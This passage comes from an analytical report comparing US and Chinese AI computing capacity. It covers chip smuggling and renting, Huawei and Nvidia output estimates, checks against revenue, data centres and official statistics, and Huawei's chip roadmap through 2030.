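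ChinaTalk's total through 2025 is 452,000 H100e, with a range of roughly 190,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's median falls well inside that range, so the two estimates are broadly consistent.

The $3.2 billion trade gap with Malaysia can explain only part of either total. If smugglers had spent all of it on B300s at $40,000 each, they would have bought 80,000 chips, or about 190,000 H100e. The true number would be lower because the money also paid for the rest of each server. Unless the chips were unusually cheap, most of Epoch AI's 660,000 must have come by other routes.

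Smuggled chips are also less useful than legally bought ones. Nvidia will not service them, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can repair them. Large clusters depend on fast repairs, so one built from smuggled chips may deliver less computing power than its H100e count suggests.

### Computing power rented abroad

In April, ChinaTalk estimated rented computing power at about 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), over a third of China's total. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put the share at about a fifth. The lower share does not necessarily mean that the rented amount fell. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI data, sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026.

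Rented chips matter more for training large models because they tend to be in bigger clusters than domestic ones. They make up a third of the computing power that Chinese developers can use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e. In April ChinaTalk had expected delays in sending data abroad to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, but the November article cites an analysis that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could have obtained Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them.

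Counting rented chips by user instead of owner can also change the ratio. Adding 1.03 million rented H100e to China's total lowers it to 4.7. If the five American companies own all those chips, subtracting them from the American total lowers the ratio further, to 4.3.

The American rule of 16 November targets this supply. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If enforcement ended all renting, China's total would fall by a fifth, and any US-to-China ratio that includes rented chips would rise by a quarter. The ratio for computing power suited to the largest training runs would rise by half.

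ChinaTalk doubts that the rule will stop everything. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on services such as short-video apps. DayOne, the company behind the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. A loose reading of the exemption could let much of that business continue. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

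There is plenty of computing power for rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting chips set aside for leading American AI laboratories leaves about 9 million available to rent. Chinese companies could have rented at most that much, and most of it surely went to other customers.

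Chinese companies have also tried to own chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have nearly doubled the Chinese-owned total without changing the total located in China.

### Yearly production

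The Huawei-Nvidia ratio depends on both the number of chips and their speed, and the difference in speed is larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Nvidia's lead in units therefore falls from 5.6 times to 3.9 times. But its average chip in 2026 is 6.6 times as fast as Huawei's, so the total computing power of its chips that year is 26 times that of Huawei's (3.9 × 6.6). At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei reaches 6% of Nvidia's total, a ratio of 17.

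McGuire gets almost the same result for 2026, 4%, from different inputs. He assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips, half Ascend 910Cs and half Ascend 950s, or about 1.27 million H100e. At 4%, Nvidia's total would be about 32 million. Both totals are around 40% higher than Epoch AI's, so the differences cancel when he divides one by the other. In his median case, with half as many Ascends, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

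Not all of Huawei's production is domestic either. Excluding chips that depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory leaves 990,000, equal to about 500,000 H100e, which gives Nvidia a 46-fold lead. If only the 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory count, the lead is close to 200-fold in arithmetic performance and 71-fold in memory bandwidth.

The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's total at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, while Epoch AI's estimate comes to about 254,000 by the measure in US export rules. This lower estimate for Huawei, more than the inclusion of other American designers, explains why the Institute's ratio is so high. In another analysis, the Institute puts Chinese production at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026.

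Comparing Nvidia with Huawei also leaves out their competitors. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, accounted for almost 4 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If TPUs are again a fifth of American-designed output in 2026, and Nvidia accounts for the rest, the American total is about 29 million and the ratio to Huawei's total rises to 33. Including Amazon's and AMD's chips would raise it further.

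By ChinaTalk's count, nine other Chinese designers, including Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon, had together supplied about 204,000 H100e, 29% as much as Huawei. If that proportion holds in 2026, Chinese output will be about 1.14 million H100e and the ratio will fall back to 25. On these assumptions, the omissions on the two sides nearly cancel.

### From yearly additions to the stock

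Production ratios overstate how much faster the United States is adding computing power than China, because American designers sell to the whole world and China also imports chips. Banyan Hill reports that, by Epoch AI's estimates, the American share of new computing power was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

The 78% share gives a rough ratio for the total AI computing power the two countries acquire in 2026. If American and Chinese designers produce about 30 million H100e, the United States gets about 23 million. China gets its own 1.14 million, plus another 0.31 million if smuggling continues at ChinaTalk's rate for 2025, which makes the ratio about 16 to 1. Legal H200 deliveries or more smuggling would lower it. The Institute for Progress estimates that sales of the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that the Trump administration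 declined to approve for China, could have brought the ratio for the year below 4 to 1.

Such yearly additions change the stock quickly because the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, the most recent year accounts for 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold.

Adding the rough 2026 figures to the earlier stocks gives the United States about 37 million H100e at the end of the year and China about 3.5 million, a ratio of 11. The Chinese figure is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate, which is 3.6 million after subtracting 1 million of rented computing power from its total of 4.6 million. Counting 1.2 million rented H100e as Chinese instead of American would lower the ratio to about 8.

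Tenfold is therefore a reasonable round number for the chips inside the two countries at the end of 2026, although it was too high a year earlier if smuggled chips are included. The calculation may overstate the change, since Epoch AI's ratio based on customs data was only about 7 for everything supplied up to June 2026.

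## Checking the estimates against revenue, data centres and official statistics

Most estimates of Huawei's output depend on guesses about wafers, yields and memory. Reports of its revenue, satellite photographs of data centres and Chinese government statistics can help test the totals. These checks are only partly independent, because some also draw on Huawei's plans or estimates of its sales.

### Huawei's revenue

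On 1 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. According to Reuters' summary (Arámburo, 2026), the story cited unnamed sources, and the $12 billion was based on orders Huawei had already received. Reuters could not verify the story.

Dividing these figures by the estimated number of chips gives about $9,400 per chip in 2025 (800,000 chips) and $8,000 in 2026 (1.5 million chips). Reported prices are mostly higher. The Standard's card prices for the start of 2026 come to about $8,600 for the 950PR and $12,900 for the 910C, at 7 yuan to the dollar. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for the 950DT.

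| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Price | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | $8,600 | $6.4 billion |
| 910C | 430,000 | $12,900 | $5.5 billion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | $20,000 | $6.4 billion |

The total is about $18 billion, 50% more than the $12 billion Huawei expected. Timing could explain the whole difference, because the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter and most of the orders behind Huawei's figure were for the 950PR. Without the 950DT, the table comes to $12 billion. The inputs are not accurate enough to expect such a close match, since large customers probably pay less than the reported card prices, and those prices may include tax.

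The mix of chips also explains why the average price falls. Between 2025 and 2026, estimated units rise by 88% but revenue by only 60%, so revenue per chip drops by about 15%. The 950PR costs a third less than the 910C, so the average price should fall by about 15% in a year when the 950PR makes up half of output.

A production delay that pushed deliveries into 2027 would be harder to detect, because revenue and units would fall together and dividing one by the other would still give a sensible price. Arámburo dates mass production of the 950PR to March, and Index.vn to April. If SMIC only started the wafers then, JPMorgan's eight-month production time would put the first finished chips in November or December, too late for Huawei to deliver 750,000 in 2026. But Tom's Hardware reports samples in January and full-scale shipments from the second half of the year, so "mass production" probably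 refers to a later step than starting the wafers.

The 2025 figures fit less well. Patel and colleagues count 653,000 910Cs that year, which would have brought in $8.4 billion at the card price. That is more than the reported total of $7.5 billion, even before adding any 910Bs. At the same price, $7.5 billion would pay for about 580,000 910Cs, leaving more than 220,000 of their 805,000 chips unaccounted for. Discounts could explain much of this gap, as could Huawei's own use, because chips it installs in its own data centres may never be recorded as sales. The unit count may also be too high.

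Some evidence supports a lower count. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies only about 300,000 in 2025. If Huawei sold nothing else, each would have brought in $25,000, almost twice the card price. At the US Commerce Department's ceiling of 200,000 chips, each would have brought in at least $37,500.

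Such averages are possible if the Financial Times's figure includes complete servers and super-nodes, which contain much more than the chips. If it covers chips alone, the revenue suggests roughly 600,000 to 800,000 chips for 2025, and the Commerce Department's figure cannot include everything Huawei sold.

Bloomberg's sources also expected at most 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. Epoch AI's estimate would require 3 million dies. The later reports on orders support the higher number, since more than half of $12 billion would buy at least 700,000 950PRs at the card price, but Huawei may fail to fill those orders.

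### The Horinger data centre

Huawei owns an AI data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it contains about 81,000 H100e and has 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity available to servers and network equipment. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world.

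The estimate starts from heat, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the building has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) describes the general procedure:

1. Analysts use satellite photographs to find when each building was finished and whether it is running. At Horinger, coloured smears over the cooling fans showed that they were turning.
2. They identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products converts this into cooling capacity.
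3. They subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which gives the IT power.
4. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, and multiply the number of chips by their speed.

Epoch AI also uses company disclosures. For Horinger, it factors in a reported rack occupancy of about 76% rather than assuming the halls are full.

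The first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. Two more followed in May and August 2026, and Epoch AI expects a fourth by the end of the year. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. It also reports two checks on the cooling method's estimate of 286 MW for all four buildings. The site's electrical substation has a capacity of 304 MW, and its backup generators have a capacity of 230 MW.

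The power estimate is therefore fairly reliable. Epoch AI's tests suggest that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Horinger means between about 120 and 240 MW. The number of chips is less certain. The published figures imply 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about twice the 910C's maximum of 700 watts. With Epoch AI's default allowance for servers that don't use Nvidia chips, each chip would need 1.2 kilowatts, and the same 170 MW could run about 140,000 910Cs.

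Satellite images do not show which chips are inside a data centre, either. Epoch AI infers the mix of chips from its estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. Any error in those estimates would carry over to the Horinger figure, so that figure cannot independently confirm them.

The site's estimated cost of $6.4 billion doesn't help check chip prices, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every data centre, including $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. At Horinger this comes to about $39,000 per chip, three times the price of a 910C card, because the rate mostly reflects what American companies pay for Nvidia systems.

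Horinger has less computing power than Colossus 2 partly because its chips are less efficient, but mostly because the site is smaller. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's. With chips that efficient, Horinger's power supply could support about 200,000 H100e, or 17% of Colossus 2. Efficiency therefore accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the 14-fold gap, and the size of the site for the remaining factor of nearly six.

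Horinger probably holds less than 4% of China's AI computing power, so it is a poor guide to the national total. It is also not the largest site with Ascends, if Epoch AI has correctly identified the chips at another Inner Mongolian campus, which ByteDance may own and use. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that this campus has 910Cs totalling 123,000 H100e, or about 162,000 chips at 0.76 H100e each. Together, the two sites would hold about 267,000 910Cs, including chips that Huawei made in 2026.

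Adding up the computing power of known data centres gives only a minimum. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites in it are American. But unlike sales and customs records, photographs can show whether a site is running.

### DeepSeek's order

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). The company intends to run its models on them and has no current plans to use them for training.

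The order equals half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and two-thirds of the 240,000 that would use Chinese memory. With four memory stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, the order would need 800,000 stacks, about half of China's estimated output for the year.

However, DeepSeek does not need the chips in 2026. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt that could begin operating in part in late 2027 or early 2028. Epoch AI allows three months to install servers in a finished building at Horinger, so Huawei could deliver most of the order during 2027. The plan is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 and with a much lower one.

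A Russian article based on Live Science, *Huawei замахнулась на ИИ-кластеры в пять раз крупнее Colossus Илона Маска*, describes a second project, a cluster of 256,000 cards that Huawei is deploying. If those are also 950DTs, the two projects need 416,000 chips, more than the whole estimated supply for 2026.

Huawei's progress with the 950DT is also unclear. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports Huawei's claim in September that its Ascend 950 SuperPoD had entered large-scale commercial use. But according to the Russian article, Huawei plans to begin delivering the system by early 2027.

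The planned order is better evidence of demand than of supply, since TechNode notes that the schedule depends on Huawei's production capacity. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. The plan suggests that an important customer expects Huawei to deliver a six-figure number of 950DTs within about 18 months. The 160,000 chips would provide about 81,000 H100e of computing power, the same as Horinger has now.

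### China's official count

The Chinese government publishes a national total for what it calls intelligent computing power, meaning the capacity of AI chips as opposed to ordinary processors. Xinhua (2026) reports a total of 2,185 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS) in FP16 at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year.

An H100 performs 989 TFLOPS at FP16, so one EFLOPS is about 1,011 H100e and the June total is 2.21 million H100e. Other official figures convert in the same way:

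| Date | Source of the count | EFLOPS | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 788 | 0.80 |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.61 |
| End of June 2026 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2,185 | 2.21 |
| End of June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.43 |

The figure in the first row comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) confirms that it is also in FP16. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the total for the end of 2025, and Internet Info Agency (2026) gives the higher figure for June.

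These totals are surprisingly close to the outside estimates. Legal imports and Chinese-designed chips came to about 1.37 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 2.03 million with smuggled chips, and the official total of 1.61 million falls between these figures. Companies with smuggled chips have good reason not to report them, so the government may be counting only some of them. Five American companies owned 14.2 million H100e, about 9 times the official Chinese total.

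The growth also looks plausible over a full year. The ministry's figures imply that China added 1.41 million H100e between June 2025 and June 2026, close to the estimate of 1.45 million for calendar 2026.

The second half of 2025 is harder to explain. The National Data Administration's December figure is 0.81 million H100e higher than the ministry's June figure, but Huawei produced only about 0.55 million in all of 2025, based on SemiAnalysis's unit counts. The market research firm IDC, which Tao cites, had projected only 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year. The two agencies may count different facilities, or some operators may have reported older equipment late.

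Coverage is the main weakness of the official statistics. They are meant to cover computing facilities inside China, so they should exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But a single national total doesn't show how much of the computing power comes from old chips, how many private companies reported, or whether any of them gave sparse speeds. If every operator had reported sparse speeds, the true total would be half the reported figure.

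Older Chinese figures are not directly comparable with the rest of the series. A 2022 Chinese index translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 140 EFLOPS of computing infrastructure in 2021 and tracked server shipments separately. Hanso (2025) cites a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, but in FP32, a 32-bit format. Comparing that target with 788 EFLOPS in FP16 would suggest that China had far exceeded it, but part of the difference arises because chips can perform more operations per second in the 16-bit format.

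### The claim of hidden capacity

In April 2026, The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post article, made a much more dramatic claim based on mismatched units. It compared an official total of 1,882 EFLOPS with China's showing in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The official figure was more than 6,000 times as large, and the article presented the gap as a possible "dark pool" of computing power.

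Part of the difference comes from the number format. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, because scientific simulations need high precision, while the ministry counts 16-bit arithmetic. According to the article, the figures are not directly comparable, and the 1,882 EFLOPS is equivalent to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS on the TOP500's standard.

No single conversion factor can be exact, because machines differ in how much speed they gain from lower precision. Jon Peddie Research found that China's LineShine supercomputer is 3.6 times as fast in a mixed-precision test as in the standard one, while American machines with accelerator chips are more than nine times as fast.

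Most of the remaining difference comes from which machines each source covers. The official statistic is meant to include AI data centres across the country, while the TOP500 includes only machines whose owners submit results, most of which are for science. China had also stopped submitting its most advanced machines, as the list's co-founder Jack Dongarra told the newspaper in 2023. China probably had unlisted supercomputers, but that doesn't show whether it also had hidden AI chips.

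By the same comparison, the United States would have an even larger "dark pool". Five American companies owned 14.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 14,000 EFLOPS at FP16. That is nearly 8,000 times the result for El Capitan, then the fastest computer on the list at about 1.8 EFLOPS.

Two months later, LineShine entered the TOP500 in first place at 2.198 EFLOPS, according to Fortune (2026). That single submission removed most of the supposed discrepancy, bringing the ratio between the official total and the list below 1,000 even though the official total had risen in the meantime.

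The official figure of 1,882 EFLOPS is better understood as 1.9 million H100e. That is close to outside analysts' earlier estimates, so it gives no reason to think they missed a very large number of chips.

### The interests behind the numbers

Nearly everyone who publishes a figure has an interest in what it shows. Huawei, for example, wants customers to believe that it can replace Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome American restrictions. But The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026) notes that Huawei's chairman did not explain how the company would deal with manufacturing bottlenecks at the September 2026 event where it promoted its new chips. Buyers can easily check Huawei's published chip speeds, so those figures are more trustworthy than its hints about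 production volume.

Nvidia also gains when Huawei looks strong, because this supports Nvidia's argument that export controls give away a market without stopping China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the policy had "already largely backfired" and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. Nvidia's annual filing is consistent with his claim about sales, as the company described itself there as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market. The filing is better evidence than an interview because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a document. But Nvidia's lost sales do not show that Huawei can produce enough chips to replace them.

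American officials can benefit from a low estimate of Huawei's output, which suggests that their export controls work, or from a high one, which helps them ask for more money and stricter rules. Jeffrey Kessler gave his figure of 200,000 chips at a hearing on his own agency's budget, where a higher figure might have served him better. That is a reason not to dismiss his figure as propaganda, though it could still be wrong.

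Supporters of export controls often rely on the gap being large. McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls should remain, and claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. But McGuire's assumptions about Huawei's production are generous, and more cautious ones would widen the gap.

Chinese officials benefit from a large national total, particularly when the government has set a target for it. SemiAnalysis sells its research to investors and the industry, so it has an incentive to produce detailed figures that nobody else has. It relies partly on private sources, so outsiders can check its conclusions only against other evidence. Epoch AI publishes its model and inputs, so a critic can change the packaging yield or the memory supply and recalculate Huawei's output.

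## Whether the gap will narrow by 2030

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Forecasts of that ratio for 2028 are based mostly on chips with public specifications and factories that companies are already equipping. Those for the 2030s depend on Huawei's stacked logic and Chinese EUV machines, neither of which has yet produced an AI chip.

### The argument that the gap will widen

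SMIC's next process, N+4, should have only about 20% higher transistor density than N+3. TSMC plans to bring its 1.6nm-class A16 process into production by 2028 and its 1.4nm-class A14 process by 2029, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's transistor density to stay about twice SMIC's throughout this period. SMIC could keep shrinking its circuits with DUV, but at a rising cost. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, lithography expert Chris Mack gives the industry's old rule of thumb that three immersion DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper once four or more are needed.

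The second premise is that Nvidia will keep improving its chips by every method available to Huawei, and from a better starting point. Its Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of logic. If both layers use TSMC's A16 process, Feynman will have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, nearly four times the 137 million that Epoch AI expects from SMIC's N+4.

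The third premise is that China makes too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Huawei to make up for slower chips by building more of them. McGuire reaches the same conclusion without modelling memory. The table shows the chip counts behind his generous scenario for Huawei, in which Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year.

| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
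|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

In this scenario, Nvidia makes 5.6 times as many chips as Huawei in 2025 but only 2.5 times as many in 2027. Huawei's share of computing power nevertheless falls by more than half, because Nvidia's average chip gets faster while Huawei is still making the Ascend 950.

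### Epoch AI's model for 2028

Epoch AI models what Huawei could make if all its memory were HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC. The scenario leaves out smuggled HBM, the stockpile and chips with slower memory, which together account for most of Huawei's output in 2026, so it is not a forecast of everything China will have.

SemiAnalysis projects that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei's share of the resulting memory is assumed to fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

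Epoch AI then splits the gap into two factors:

gap = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's computing power per GB ÷ Huawei's)

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, domestic HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

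The gap therefore halves in this scenario. Huawei's HBM supply grows almost seven times as fast as Nvidia's in this model, which contradicts the premise that Chinese memory grows slowly. Most of that gain is lost because each GB supports relatively less computing power.

Some of that loss comes from Huawei's designs. The 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT has 10.4 TFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic per GB of memory. The Ascend 960, which Epoch AI treats as Huawei's main chip in 2028, has twice the speed but three times the memory, or 6.9 TFLOPS per GB. This drop accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the widening from 2.7 to 9, and Nvidia's faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 2.2. Huawei gets more memory bandwidth in return, which helps when a model generates text.

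The largest uncertainty for Nvidia is how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have. Early reports gave it 1,000 GB, but Nvidia is now considering as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. At 192 GB, Nvidia could make a third more chips from the same HBM, and the gap would grow from 100 times to about 130 times. The main risk for Huawei is delay. A one-year delay in CXMT's expansion would roughly halve Huawei's output in 2028. Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

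The ratio could move in the opposite direction when all sources of memory are counted. To hold Nvidia's lead at 26 times in 2028, Huawei would need about 3.8 million H100e, almost four times what Epoch AI expects from domestic HBM. The other 2.8 million would have to come from smuggled HBM or from chips with slower memory. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times as much HBM as the domestic supply would raise the total to 11 million H100e. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion even at a very low price, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.

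### Huawei's revised roadmap

Epoch AI built this model before Huawei revised its plans on 17 September 2026. The Straits Times reports that the Ascend 960DT will now arrive in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late 2027. The specifications below are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, and the older dates are from its *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, which covers the 2025 plan. Nvidia's Rubin is included for comparison.

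| Chip | Date in 2025 plan | Date now | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | No separate entry | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | None | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19–22 |

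The 980's speeds are preliminary. The 960DT matches Nvidia's H200 in arithmetic speed, at about 2 PFLOPS of dense FP8, and has twice its bandwidth. Tom's Hardware compares it unfavourably with the H200, but uses 4 PFLOPS for the H200, which appears to be the sparse figure. McGuire did not expect Huawei to pass the H200 until the end of 2027.

The new dates weaken the prominent claim, made by both McGuire and Epoch AI, that the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips will be around 17 times in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 is Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the 950's 2 PFLOPS. The ratio falls to 8.75 once the 960DT is on sale, and is 4.4 against the 960PR.

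However, the 4.4 figure applies only to 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running models. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that Huawei doubled the 960PR's planned FP4 speed, but its FP8 speed is the same as the 960DT's. Huawei also raised the 970's planned FP4 speed from 8 to 14 PFLOPS while cutting its FP8 speed from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS. Measured in H100e based on FP8, the revised 970 would be slightly worse than the original plan, but it would be much better for serving 4-bit models.

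The lag in years also depends on the number format. Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind because the 970 was expected to approach the performance of Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024. At FP4, the 970 should now slightly exceed Nvidia's B300 from 2025, which would make the lag three years, but at FP8 it remains slower than both Nvidia chips.

Releasing the 960DT earlier won't raise total computing power much if HBM is the limit, because the chip has the same computing power per GB of memory as the 144 GB version of the 950DT and less than the 96 GB version. It also needs faster memory. Reaching 9.6 TB/s would take about eight stacks of HBM3E, which CXMT was only preparing to make in small quantities in late 2026, so large deliveries early in 2027 are doubtful unless Huawei has another source.

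The 960PR could matter more. It has the same bandwidth per GB as the 950PR, which suggests that Huawei will again use slower and more plentiful memory. Epoch AI had seen no sign that Huawei planned more such chips. Each 960PR is worth about 1 H100e, so making 750,000 in 2028 would raise Huawei's output from 1 million to about 1.75 million H100e and shrink the gap from 100-fold to 57-fold. Holding the overall ratio at 26 would take about 2.8 million.

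McGuire's calculation changes less. He assumes that all 4 million of Huawei's chips in 2027 are Ascend 950s. If half were 960s, Huawei's computing power would be 3% of Nvidia's instead of 2%.

### Larger packages and more wafers

The 950 and 960 both use N+3, so the 960's extra speed has to come mainly from more silicon or better circuit design. If Huawei relies on silicon alone, the 960 would need four 400 mm² dies instead of two, the 970 would need six on the slightly denser N+4, and the 980 would need twelve. Twelve dies would cover 4,800 mm², more than five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

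TSMC plans packages with 9.5 times that exposure area in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, including the memory. Huawei's packaging partners would need to approach that scale by 2029. Each added die makes a package more likely to fail. If attaching a die works 97% of the time, 94% of two-die packages survive but only 69% of twelve-die packages do, and each failure wastes up to twelve good dies. These are upper estimates of the silicon Huawei needs, because it can reduce that amount by improving the design or raising clock speeds.

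Making more chips like the 960PR would also require more wafers. At the middle defect density used earlier, a wafer gives about 50 working dies. Making 2.8 million four-die chips would therefore take about 23,000 wafers a month, allowing for an 80% packaging yield. SMIC could supply that many if it expands as fast as SemiAnalysis forecasts, but the figure is higher than Nikkei's estimate of China's output in early 2026.

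Faster expansion at SMIC would therefore first increase production of the chips with slower memory. Imported DUV machines could support that expansion for some years, but Chinese machines will contribute little before 2030. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the first production of these machines as a move towards limited commercial deployment. AI Futures Project expects commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines only in the mid-2030s.

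### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also makes a rougher estimate for 2030. It assumes that China can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts forecast, and uses 30% of them for HBM. China would then have 18 times as much HBM wafer capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei could make 3 to 4.5 million chips in 2030 with the specifications that Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 980, equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s.

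Epoch AI had to guess those specifications and assumed 16 PFLOPS at FP4, which implies 8 at FP8. Huawei has since announced 28 PFLOPS at FP4 but only 7.2 at FP8. Using Huawei's FP8 figure lowers the estimate to about 11 to 16 million H100e.

SMIC might not be able to supply enough logic dies for the optimistic case. Each 400 mm² die in the Ascend 950 provides about 0.25 H100e, or 0.3 if made on a process that is 20% denser. At 50 working dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei alone would need 80,000 to 125,000 wafers a month to produce 12 to 18 million H100e. Halving the defects would cut that to about 50,000 to 73,000. SemiAnalysis forecasts 80,000 advanced wafers a month for all of SMIC's customers in 2027. The optimistic case therefore needs a large expansion of logic production or much better yields, as well as the memory.

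The 12 to 18 million H100e equal 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, its lead would fall to about 7 times by 2030. But Epoch AI expects that output to roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028. If that continued, Nvidia would make over 400 million H100e in 2030 and its lead would be 24 to 36 times, about the same as in 2026 or larger. If output grew 40% a year after 2028, the lead would be 11 to 16 times. Even 12 to 18 million H100e would therefore narrow the gap only if Nvidia's growth slowed.

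### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan for faster chips is LogicFolding, its name for splitting a circuit between two or more layers of logic and bonding the layers face to face. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many can fit above each square millimetre. Some signals also take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one, so the chip can run faster or at a lower voltage.

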